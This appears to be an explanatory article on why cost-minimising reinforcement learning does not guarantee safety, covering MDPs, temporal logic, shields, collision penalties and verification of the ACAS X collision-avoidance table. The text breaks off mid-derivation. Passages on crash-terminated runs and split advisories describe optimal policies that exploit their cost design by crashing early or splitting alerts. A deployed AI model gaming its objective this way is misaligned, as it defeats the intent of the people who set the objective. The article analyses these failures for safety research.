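# Why cost-optimal reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety, and what formal methods add

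## Policies, expected cost and temporal-logic requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a cost or reward after each one. The usual aim is to minimize the average cost over many runs. Builders of aircraft, cars and robots often also need assurance that a particular bad event never occurs, or occurs with at most some small stated probability. Formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about systems mathematically, provide ways to state such requirements exactly and compute whether a system meets them. Both fields model the world as a Markov decision process, so they can be combined.

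### A robot on six squares

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action available in a state, a probability distribution over next states. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, use the example of a robot crossing rough ground, laid out as two rows of three squares. Each square is a state. The robot picks a direction, and obstacles sometimes send it somewhere else. With plain names for the squares, the moves are:

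| Square | Move | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Start (top left) | east | hazard 0.6, start 0.4 |
| Start | south | left exit 0.8, hazard 0.1, passage 0.1 |
| Hazard (top middle) | east | right exit 1 |
| Hazard | south | passage 0.5, right exit 0.5 |
| Passage (bottom middle) | east | depot 1 |
| Passage | west | left exit 0.6, passage 0.4 |
| Depot (bottom right) | north | right exit 0.9, depot 0.1 |
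| Depot | west | passage 1 |
| Left exit (bottom left), right exit (top right) | none | the robot stays there for good |

The probabilities depend only on the current square and the chosen move, not on how the robot got there. Every guarantee computed from an MDP depends on that assumption and on the numbers in the table being correct.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a distribution over actions, from the state or from the history so far. Many papers call it a strategy, scheduler or controller. Often a policy needs only the current state, but sometimes it also needs some of the history. Suppose the robot has three moves to reach an exit. If it is in the passage with two moves left, it should go east and then north, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If it is there with one move left, it should go west, because the eastern route is now too long. The policy therefore has to track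 the number of moves left as well as the robot's position.

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced chain, which moves from state to state by chance alone. If the policy chooses east or south at the start with probability 0.5 each, the chain goes from start to hazard with probability 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.35. The probability of a collision in an MDP is defined only under a particular policy, or as the lowest or highest value over all policies.

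### Expected cost, learned or computed

The expected total cost of a policy is the sum of its action costs along a run, averaged over all runs and weighted by their probabilities. Kwiatkowska and Parker assign a cost of 1 to each of the robot's moves and look for the policy that reaches an exit in the fewest moves on average. From the hazard, the robot can reach an exit by moving east once. From the passage, going west takes x moves on average, where x = 1 + 0.4x, so x = 5/3. From the start, going south then costs 1 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 · 5/3 = 19/15, or about 1.27 moves, and no policy has a lower expected cost. In this calculation, the hazard is only a square one move from an exit, and the average can be low even if some runs go badly.

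A run that never ends may have an infinite total cost. Reinforcement learning therefore often uses discounted cost, which multiplies a cost incurred i steps later by γ^i for some γ below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it also gives little weight to accidents that happen late in a run. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about a third of the same cost now.

Q-learning finds a policy with the lowest expected cost without knowing the table of probabilities. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move, with cost c and next state s′, it shifts the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards c + γ · min Q(s′,a′), the cost of the move plus the discounted lowest estimate from the new square. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.1 and the estimate for going south from the start is 1.0. The robot goes south at a cost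 of 1 and slips into the passage, where the lowest estimate is 1.6. The new estimate is 1.0 + 0.1 · (1 + 1.6 − 1.0) = 1.16. Under standard conditions on α and the costs, the estimates converge to the true optimal costs, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Dynamic programming reaches the same optimum from a known model by repeating the same kind of update with exact averages instead of single samples, so the robot doesn't have to move. Q-learning's need to try every action is a problem for safety because those actions include going east from the start.

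### Requirements about whole runs

In everyday speech a safety requirement is one about harm. In temporal logic the word has a more technical sense, which goes back to Leslie Lamport and which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set beside an exact definition of its counterpart. A property is a set of infinite runs, the acceptable ones. It is a safety property if every unacceptable run contains a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable. "The robot never enters the hazard" qualifies: the moment it enters, the run has failed, and a finite record of the run is enough to prove it. A liveness property is one for which no finite beginning is ever beyond repair. "The robot eventually reaches the depot" is of this sort, because however long it has wandered, some sequence of squares would still satisfy the requirement. (Alpern and Schneider count all sequences of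 states here, including ones the robot has no way to produce. A robot stuck in an exit has lost its chance of reaching the depot, but the property remains a liveness property.)

Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "Reach the depot, and stay off the hazard until then." Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. Adding a deadline can change the classification. "Reach the depot within ten moves" is a safety property because the first ten moves are enough to determine whether it holds.

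Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for properties of this kind. It takes labels on states, such as *hazard* or *depot*, joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds four operators:

- X, "next": X *exit* holds if the robot's first move takes it to an exit.
- F, "eventually": F *depot* holds if the robot reaches the depot at some point.
- G, "always": G not *hazard* holds if the robot never stands on the hazard.
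- U, "until": (not *hazard*) U *depot* holds if the robot reaches the depot and keeps off the hazard up to that moment.

The operators can be nested, so G F *depot* requires the robot to visit the depot infinitely often. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three textbook control exercises in this notation: balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, driving an underpowered car up a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G *up*.

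An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, but a policy can produce many different runs, so a requirement on a policy also needs a probability. A hard requirement is that the bad event have probability zero under the model, while a bounded-risk requirement allows a probability up to a stated threshold. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that deciding whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1 requires knowing only which transitions are possible. A wrong 0.1 in the robot's table therefore doesn't affect a hard guarantee as long as the table gives probability zero to exactly the transitions that are impossible, but it can invalidate a bounded-risk guarantee, which depends on the values of the probabilities.

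### Computing the lowest risk

The robot cannot reach the hazard from the passage, the depot or either exit, so merging these four of the six squares into a single state, "clear", does not change the probability that it ever enters the hazard. The three remaining states are the start, the hazard and clear. From the start, choosing east leads to the hazard with probability 0.6 and back to the start with probability 0.4, while choosing south leads to the hazard with probability 0.1 and to clear with probability 0.9.

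Let p(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching the hazard from state s. Set p(hazard) = 1 and p(clear) = 0, begin with p(start) = 0, and repeat

p(s) = min over a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. In the first round east gives 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6 and south gives 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, so p(start) becomes 0.1. In the second round east gives 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.64 and south again gives 0.1. The value has stopped changing, so 0.1 is the answer, and the policy that achieves it takes the minimising action, south. After n rounds the number is the lowest probability of entering the hazard within n moves. Replacing "min" with "max" gives the worst policy instead: 0.6, then 0.84, then 0.936, climbing towards 1 as the robot keeps pushing east.

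These two numbers are used for different problems, model checking and controller synthesis. Model checking means computing, from a model, whether or with what probability a system meets a specification. In classical verification of an MDP, this means checking whether *every* policy meets the specification. Controller synthesis means computing a policy that meets it. If the requirement is "enter the hazard with probability at most 0.2", verification fails because some policy has risk 1, but synthesis succeeds because going south has risk 0.1. Kwiatkowska and Parker treat the two as dual problems that the same computation solves.

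No policy for this robot meets the hard requirement, since both moves from the start can lead to the hazard. Someone therefore has to choose a limit on the risk, and a stricter limit can lower the chance of reaching the depot. With no limit, the best chance is 0.5, by going east through the hazard. If the risk may be at most 0.1, the robot must go south, and its best chance falls to 0.15. For a limit of 0.3, Kwiatkowska and Parker find a best value of 41/180, about 0.23, with a policy that randomises at the start and goes east about a third of the time. A policy without randomness cannot take advantage of this higher limit, because a first move east carries a risk of at least 0.6.

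On larger models the iteration seldom converges exactly, so software stops when the values change by less than some tolerance. Forejt and colleagues warn that the error in the result can still exceed that tolerance. In one of their examples the tolerance is 0.001 and the true probability is 0.75, but the computation stops at 0.74849, an error of 0.0015. An error of that size is harmless there but might not be for a requirement of one in a million. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) cites newer variants that do bound the error. Model size is the other practical limit, though the number of states is a poor guide to running time. In the benchmarks of Forejt and colleagues, plain value iteration solved a model with 1.87 million states in under 17 seconds but took more than six minutes on one with 166,000 states, which needed about 70,000 rounds.

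### Rules that depend on the past

The iteration only handles questions about whether the system reaches certain states, but many rules concern the order of events. Suppose the hazard is wet paint and the depot must stay clean, so a robot that has crossed the paint may not enter the depot. Whether entering the depot breaks this rule depends on where the robot has been, which can't be determined from its current square alone.

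The remedy is to run a small monitoring automaton alongside the MDP. It has three states, "clean", "painted" and "violated". It starts in clean, switches to painted when the robot enters the hazard, and switches from painted to violated when the robot enters the depot. The product of the MDP and the automaton is a new MDP whose states are pairs, such as (passage, clean) and (passage, painted). Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the robot corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. Checking the rule about order therefore reduces to a reachability problem for pairs that contain "violated", which the iteration above solves.

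The policy that goes south from the start, south from the hazard and east from the passage breaks the rule with probability 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. On the product, a policy can go east from (passage, clean) and west from (passage, painted), which reduces the violation probability to zero and leaves the chance of a clean arrival at 0.1. On the original grid, this improved policy needs one bit of memory, which the automaton supplies.

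The same construction works for any safety property whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. Forejt and colleagues use the rule that a device must warn before it shuts down. Their device detects a fault and issues the warning with probability 0.8; otherwise it shuts down at once. The product therefore reaches its error state with probability 0.2, and the rule holds with probability 0.8. Liveness properties such as G F *depot* need automata that accept or reject infinite runs. In the worst case, the time needed to check an arbitrary LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but only polynomially with the size of the MDP.

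### Before learning, during a decision, after training

All of this assumes a model, but a reinforcement learner often starts without one. Combining formal methods with learning makes sense when the designer knows part of the model, for instance how the robot moves but not what each move costs. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) study this case in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*. Before learning begins, they use the known part of the model to compute a permissive strategy, a rule that allows several actions in each state. The strategy is safe if every policy that chooses among those actions meets the risk bound. The learner then tries only the allowed actions. For the grid robot with a risk limit of 0.2, this means removing "east" from the start square before the first trial.

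Another method is to use a shield, a component computed from a model that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent learns or runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes approaches in which a monitor checks each intended action and substitutes a fallback whenever it cannot prove the action safe with respect to the model. Some shields do this computation at every step, which takes time, and those that compute the reachable states cover only a limited number of steps ahead. Others look up results computed in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one offline computation before training and tests the shield in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. Over five training runs per setting, the unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling in, while shielded agents reached high reward early with few violations.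 Some violations remain possible because a bounded-risk shield only limits their probability; guaranteeing zero would take a hard safety requirement that can be met in the environment.

After training, the policy is fixed, and model checking applies to the chain it induces. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, defines the probability of a property under a specific policy in this way. The calculation is simpler than synthesis because there are no choices left to minimise over. Developers can use it to reject a dangerous policy before deployment, but it does not prevent accidents during training. If the grid robot had learned to go east from the start, the check would return a risk of 1, but the robot would already have crossed the hazard in most of its practice runs.

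## A delivery robot whose cheapest route is unsafe

A robot carries parcels between two buildings and can take one of three routes. The yard route is short but crosses a loading yard full of forklifts. The alley is slower and has less traffic. The ring road is a long detour with no traffic. The numbers are hypothetical. Each route counts as a single action, so the MDP contains one decision.

| Route | Expected cost | Probability of a collision |
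|---|---|---|
| Yard | 1 | 0.20 |
| Alley | 8 | 0.10 |
| Ring road | 10 | 0 |

The robot must keep its collision probability at or below 0.10 per delivery, which is a bounded-risk requirement. A learner that minimises expected cost chooses the route through the yard, where the collision risk is twice the limit. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the cost does not include collisions.

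### Charging for collisions

The usual fix is to add a penalty C for each collision and minimise the expected total, which for each route is its cost plus C times its collision probability.

| C | Yard | Alley | Ring road | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 | yard |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 | yard |
| 45 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | yard and ring road tie |
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 10 | ring road |
| 100 | 21 | 18 | 10 | ring road |

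Below C = 45 the yard has the lowest total, and above 45 the ring road does. The alley never has the lowest total, because it beats the ring road only when C is below 20 and beats the yard only when C is above 70. Yet the alley is the cheapest single route that meets the requirement. If a designer gradually raises C, the robot switches from the yard, with a 20% risk, to the ring road, with no risk but ten times the original cost.

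The average of the yard's and the ring road's totals is 5.5 + 0.10C, and the alley's total is 8 + 0.10C. The alley's total is 2.5 above that average for every C, so at least one of the other two routes always has a lower total.

### The cost-risk plane

The same fact is easier to see in a plot of cost against risk. Y is the yard, A is the alley, R is the ring road, and M is the midpoint between Y and R.

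```
risk
0.20  |  Y
0.15  |         .
0.10  |               M       A
0.05  |                      .
0.00  +-----------------------------R
      0  1           5.5      8     10   cost
```

For a given C, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and a larger C makes the line flatter. As the line slides towards the lower left, the last route it touches has the lowest total. A steep line touches Y last and a flat one touches R last. At C = 45, the line touches both at once. No line touches A last, because A lies to the upper right of the segment from Y to R.

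The convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band takes when it snaps tight around them. Minimizing a weighted sum of cost and risk can only select points on the lower-left part of the hull's boundary. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for problems with several objectives, gives the standard terms. An option is nondominated if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. A nondominated option is *supported* if some choice of weights makes it optimal, and *unsupported* otherwise. Among the three fixed routes, the alley is nondominated and unsupported. If it cost 5 instead of 8, it would lie on the lower-left side of the segment, and any penalty between 40 and 50 would select it.

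Unsupported options also occur in less artificial settings. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, another mineral, or both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if that site holds less ore, it may not earn the most at any pair of mineral prices. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) proves the general limitation in work on drones that schedule computing jobs, where all-or-nothing choices about where to run a job create gaps of this kind.

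Learning agents run into the same problem. In the experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), an agent trained with 11 different weightings still failed to recover the full set of nondominated solutions. Chebyshev scalarisation, a different formula that scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, did substantially better but also missed some. For the delivery robot, with an ideal of cost 1 and risk 0 and weights of 1 on cost and 50 on risk, the yard scores 10, the ring road 9 and the alley 7 (the larger of 7 · 1 and 0.10 · 50). The alley has the smallest shortfall, so it is best. However, the score of a whole run no longer equals the sum of the scores of its steps. As Roijers and colleagues explain, dynamic programming and Q-learning both depend on that sum, so these standard methods stop working.

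### Tossing a coin between two routes

The robot can reach point M by choosing between two routes at random. Before each delivery it tosses a fair coin and takes the yard on heads and the ring road on tails. The expected cost is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 10 = 5.5 and the collision probability is 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.10. This policy meets the requirement, and its expected cost is 2.5 lower than the alley's. A biased coin that sends the robot through the yard with probability 2/9 has the same expected cost as the alley, 8, but a collision probability of only about 0.044.

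So the alley is dominated only if the designer permits randomisation. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the values randomised policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. Mixing Y and R achieves values between theirs, and some of these dominate the alley's. Roijers and colleagues conclude from this that unsupported options matter only to someone who insists on a deterministic policy and whose preferences a weighted sum doesn't capture.

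The penalty method still can't reliably produce the fair coin, because no penalty makes it better than every alternative. At C = 45, the yard, the ring road and every mixture of the two have the same total of 10, so the learner may return any of them, including "always take the yard". At any other C, it returns a pure route. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same failure, in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action with probability 0.1. That policy is optimal only when the penalty is 10, and at that penalty every other probability from 0 to 1 is optimal too. The paper calls penalties alone "ill-suited" to tasks that allow a non-zero risk.

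Multi-objective model checking does find the randomised policy, because it keeps the risk limit as a constraint. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) compute whether a single policy can satisfy several LTL properties, each with its required probability. They first turn the properties into questions about reaching certain states, then set up a linear program, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Its unknowns are essentially the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. These numbers must balance, because a policy can leave a state only as often as it enters it. A solution gives a policy that picks actions at random in each state, with probabilities proportional to those numbers.

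The delivery robot's linear program has only three unknowns, the probabilities y, a and r of taking the yard, the alley and the ring road:

minimise y + 8a + 10r, subject to 0.20y + 0.10a ≤ 0.10 and y + a + r = 1.

The solution is y = r = 0.5, and finding it did not require deciding how many units of cost a collision is worth. Etessami and colleagues' algorithm solves larger models in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, though the resulting policy may need memory as well as randomisation. Drawing the complete trade-off curve can be harder. They show that its number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, though approximating the curve to within a chosen percentage remains feasible.

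The coin may still be unacceptable, because it sends the robot through the yard on half of its deliveries, each with a 20% risk of collision. Over 1,000 deliveries the alley and the coin both lead to about 100 collisions, but under the coin all of them happen in the yard, during about 500 trips. Someone who works there could reasonably object that the 10% average includes deliveries that avoid the yard. Roijers and colleagues raise a similar worry about medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by a coin toss may be unethical. The phrase "collision probability at most 0.10" could mean an average across deliveries, or it could mean that no delivery may *knowingly* start with a risk above 10%. The second reading rules out the yard and leaves the alley, at cost 8, as the best option.

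### How large a penalty is large enough?

The case for penalties is much stronger when the requirement is hard, meaning zero risk. If a finite MDP has a zero-risk policy and all expected costs are finite, then for any given penalty, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. There are finitely many such policies, so those with nonzero risk have a smallest risk, which is 0.10 for the delivery robot. Every risky policy is worse than the zero-risk one if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of the zero-risk policy over the cheapest one, divided by this smallest risk. For the robot, this bound is (10 − 1)/0.10 = 90, twice the true threshold of 45.

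Massiani and colleagues prove a related theorem for systems without randomness, including continuous ones. It assumes a limit on how long the system can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. Under that assumption, some finite penalty always produces the best safe policy, and so does any larger one. A designer could therefore set C to a million without calculating the exact threshold.

That works on paper for the delivery robot as long as zero risk is really what the designer wants. But suppose that roadworks raise the cost of the ring road to 1,000. The alley is now a supported point, with the lowest total for every C between 70 and 9,920, and only above 9,920 does the robot take the ring road. A penalty of 50, which was enough for zero risk under the old costs, now sends the robot through the yard. A penalty of 10,000 makes it pay 1,000 per delivery when the alley would have met the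 10% requirement for 8. The right penalty thus depends on the costs of all the routes, which a learner does not know when it starts. (Junges and colleagues avoid this dependence by fixing the safe choices before the robot learns any costs.)

Several groups have tried to derive the penalty from the problem. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) uses two quantities. The diameter D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to end a run. The controllability K is, roughly, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. The penalty is the gap between the maximum and minimum rewards, multiplied by D/K. If each unit of the delivery robot's cost is one time step, D is 10 and K is 0.10, so the formula gives 100. With the 1,000-step ring road it gives 10,000, close to the true threshold. The result is better read as a penalty that is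 always high enough than as the exact boundary the paper presents, because a penalty of 50 already suffices in the original example.

Calculating D and K requires knowledge of every policy's behaviour, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty from its own value estimates as it learns. In an unpredictable environment, the estimate rises each time the agent enters an unsafe state, so the agent has to have accidents to improve it. In their tests on a small grid world with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own, agents trained with small penalties fell in more often, and large penalties lengthened training. According to *CSPO* (2026), part of the difficulty is noise, since a large penalty coefficient can increase the variance of the gradient estimates that drive learning, and it can also make the final behaviour too cautious. The theorem that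 larger penalties do no harm applies to exact optima, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it also holds for neural networks.

Past the threshold, a larger penalty doesn't add any safety margin either. The robot takes the same ring road at C = 46 and at C = 46 million. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars it cannot see. With a penalty for collisions only, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the pillars, and with pillars 25 mm larger in radius, its rate of collision-free success fell below 10%. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Penalizing the arm for coming close to the pillars widened the gap to 47.9 mm and kept the success rate above 88%, but made the path about 19% longer.

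Sometimes no policy has zero risk. Suppose the ring road costs 10 with a collision probability of 0.010, and driving it at walking pace costs 1,000 with a probability of 0.009. Any penalty above 990,000 selects walking pace. The robot then incurs an extra cost of 990 per delivery to prevent one collision in a thousand deliveries, and a large enough penalty would make it accept any finite cost for any reduction in risk. An infinite penalty is no better, because it can leave the policies unranked. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a study of training language models under a hard limit, notes that if no policy can satisfy the limit, every policy's value falls to minus infinity. Massiani and colleagues suggest switching to a bounded-risk requirement in this situation, which is where they found penalties unsuitable.

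### Collisions in the distant future

So far a collision has counted in full whenever it happens, but discounting gives later collisions less weight. At γ = 0.99, a collision 1,000 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A penalty of 10,000 shrinks to roughly 0.43, so the robot would accept a guaranteed collision at that distance to save one unit of cost now. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed about 23,000.

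*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets a discounted safety value as the probability of staying safe until a random end. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to assuming that each step has a 1% chance of being the last, so a policy that always crashes at step 1,000 has a safety value of about 0.99996. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) points out that discounted risk can never exceed the true risk, and suggests that a learner could also keep an undiscounted estimate and use it to check the limit.

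Massiani and colleagues calculate how fast the required penalty grows as failure takes longer to trigger it. In their example, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. The penalty applies only when it hits the floor. When the fall takes as long as the robot's discounting time-scale, a penalty of about 4.4 keeps it on the shelf. When the fall takes five times as long, their formula gives about 295, and at ten times as long it gives about 43,900. They recommend penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, which here is going over the edge. Less discounting also helps, but only up to a point, because it also gives more weight to the losses from staying on the shelf.

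### Runs that end at a crash

In many simulators, a crash ends the run, so no further costs accrue. Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 per minute and has 100 minutes of work left. Finishing the shift costs 100, while crashing in the next minute costs 1 + C, where C is the penalty for a crash. For any C below 99, the optimal policy is to crash at once.

Averages over several runs can hide this. If a route costs 20 to complete and half the robots crash as they set off, its mean cost is about 10, the same as the ring road's. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a minimal example with an unsafe state one step from the start and the goal two steps away. Each step costs 1, and reaching either state ends the run. Without an extra penalty, the optimal policy goes straight to the unsafe state. The agent heads for the goal only when entering the unsafe state costs more than 2.

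One remedy, used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), is to keep a crashed agent in the unsafe state and give it a penalty of C at every later step, for a discounted total of 100C at γ = 0.99. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter by giving each safe step a reward of 1 instead of a cost. Leaving the safe set ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), again 100 at γ = 0.99. Since every further safe step adds reward, ending the run early never benefits the agent.

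### Accidents during training

All of these calculations concern the policy that training produces. Suppose that C is 100 and the robot has identified the ring road as its best route from the first day. A common way to keep learning is to choose a route at random 10% of the time. Over 10,000 deliveries, the robot makes about 1,000 random choices, spread evenly over three routes with an average collision risk of 0.10. It therefore has about 100 collisions during training, although its final policy has none. In practice it would have more, because it has to collide a few times before it can tell that the yard is dangerous.

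Some algorithms never stop exploring because their objective includes a reward for randomness. For these algorithms, a large penalty no longer guarantees zero risk, but *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough one makes the learner safe to within any chosen tolerance above zero.

A penalty affects the robot's choices only through its learned estimates, so it can't protect the robot until those estimates are accurate. Restricting the available actions can protect it from the start. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) describes a quadcopter that explores at random during training, but only among controllers that its designers have already certified to keep the tracking error within bounds. The quadcopter's reward contains no safety penalty. Similarly, closing off the yard before the first trip would keep the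 delivery robot's random choices within the 10% limit.

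## The ACAS X collision-avoidance table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots how to avoid them. Its designers used the delivery robot's penalty method on a much larger scale. They assigned a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to alerts, then computed the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. Researchers in theorem proving later searched that policy for dangerous advice and found billions of suspect entries in its table. Most were less serious than one might assume from the count, but at least one led to a design change.

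Airliners currently rely on an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes TCAS as a set of hand-written rules that project both aircraft forward in straight lines, and cites an estimate that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond. But as traffic grew, TCAS produced more and more unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict the effects of changing a rule. It also worked poorly when pilots didn't behave as the rules assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic control instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory.

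### From costs to a table

In the airliner version of ACAS X, the MDP describes an encounter between the pilot's aircraft and another, called the intruder. A state has five components: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the two lose horizontal separation. The system gives only vertical advice, so τ can summarize the horizontal motion. The actions are 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", plus "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot.

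A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large cost. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it, or reversing it from climb to descend carries a small cost, because needless or contradictory alerts erode pilots' trust. The transition probabilities treat the intruder's acceleration and the pilot's response delay as random. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) reconstructs an early version of ACAS X in which a pilot who has not yet followed a new climb or descend advisory starts to do so with probability 1/6 each second.

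Dynamic programming works backwards from τ = 0. Let T_t(s,a) be the expected cost of giving advisory a in state s with t seconds left and choosing optimally afterwards. T_0 is the cost of a near-collision if the heights are within 100 feet, and zero otherwise. For each earlier second,

T_t(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ P(s,a,s′) · min T_{t−1}(s′,a′),

where c(s,a) is the cost of the advisory itself, the sum runs over next states s′ and the minimum over the next advisory a′. Forty rounds cover the last forty seconds. The early version had 4,815,720 states. Since every encounter ends at τ = 0, the question of when to stop iterating never arises.

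Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a near-collision has a cost of 1,000 and an alert has a cost of 1. An alert is then worth giving only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.001. When the aircraft are so close that no manoeuvre can separate them, an alert can't help, so the optimal policy doesn't give one. Katz and colleagues' plots of a simplified policy show this region as a notch close to the intruder. They also show a second notch further out, where both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height. The optimal policy waits there because the intruder will probably drift up or down, which will make it clear which way to manoeuvre.

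In flight, ACAS X looks up the score of each advisory and picks the best. A real state usually falls between grid points, so the system interpolates. With grid points at height differences of 100 and 150 feet, for instance, an advisory's score at 130 feet is 0.4 times its score at 100 plus 0.6 times its score at 150, and the other variables work the same way. To allow for sensor error, ACAS X averages the scores over several possible states, weighted by their probabilities. It then adds "online" costs for matters outside the MDP, for example to suppress descend advisories near the ground. (The table takes up a lot of memory, which is why researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it.)

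A computer calculated the ACAS X policy table from stated probabilities and costs instead of learning it by trial and error, so a bad entry can't result from too little training. Barring a programming mistake, it has to come from the costs, the model of flight, or the approximations that made the calculation feasible.

### Checking the policy against its own model

Probabilistic model checking can test such a policy on the same kind of model that produced it. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou did this for the early version, starting each encounter forty seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Over all starting states, the highest probability of a near-collision was 6.92 · 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always responds at once, it was 2.30 · 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. So nearly all the risk in the model comes from pilots who respond late or not at all.

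Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found that the costs failed to discourage "split advisories", in which the system issues an alert, withdraws it and then issues another. In one generated encounter, the system advises a climb, withdraws the alert for a second, and then advises a descent. A direct switch from climb to descend would have incurred the reversal cost, whereas withdrawing the alert earned a small reward and the new alert may have cost less than a reversal. They offer this only as a possible explanation, but if it is right, the split advisory is optimal because the costs penalise only reversals that happen in a single step.

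The spacing of the grid also affected safety. The two researchers recomputed the policy on finer grids with the same costs, expecting fewer near-collisions. The new policies had better expected total costs, but they achieved this through far fewer alerts, and their probability of a near-collision was significantly higher. The optimum was more accurate but less safe because the same costs led to a different balance between alerts and collisions on the finer grid.

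To remedy this, they set targets for near-collisions, alerts and the other criteria, then searched for costs whose optimal policy meets them. On their most detailed model, a policy found this way on a grid twice as fine had 2.31 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.90 for the original, and gave about 1% more alerts. These encounters are deliberately dangerous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary flight. The search can only return supported policies, so it would miss any equivalent of the delivery robot's alley.

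All these probabilities depend on the assumption that the intruder accelerates at random, which Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call implausible in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. If the assumption is wrong, the error affects both the table and the check on it.

### A safe region for one advisory

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a separate model without probabilities. In this model, both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course and speed, and only the own aircraft changes its vertical speed. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near-collision.

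When a pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and reacts at once, she has to accelerate upwards at g/4 or more until she reaches that rate, and then climb at least that fast. Her lowest possible path comes from accelerating at exactly g/4 and then holding exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Every other way of complying keeps her on or above that path. So if the intruder is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, she is safe however she complies.

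Let r be the horizontal distance in feet, w the closing speed, and h the intruder's height above the own aircraft at the start. Let v be the own aircraft's vertical speed and u the advised one, both measured relative to the intruder, with v below u. With a = g/4, the height of the minimal path after t seconds is

m(t) = vt + at²/2 until t = (u − v)/a, and m(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

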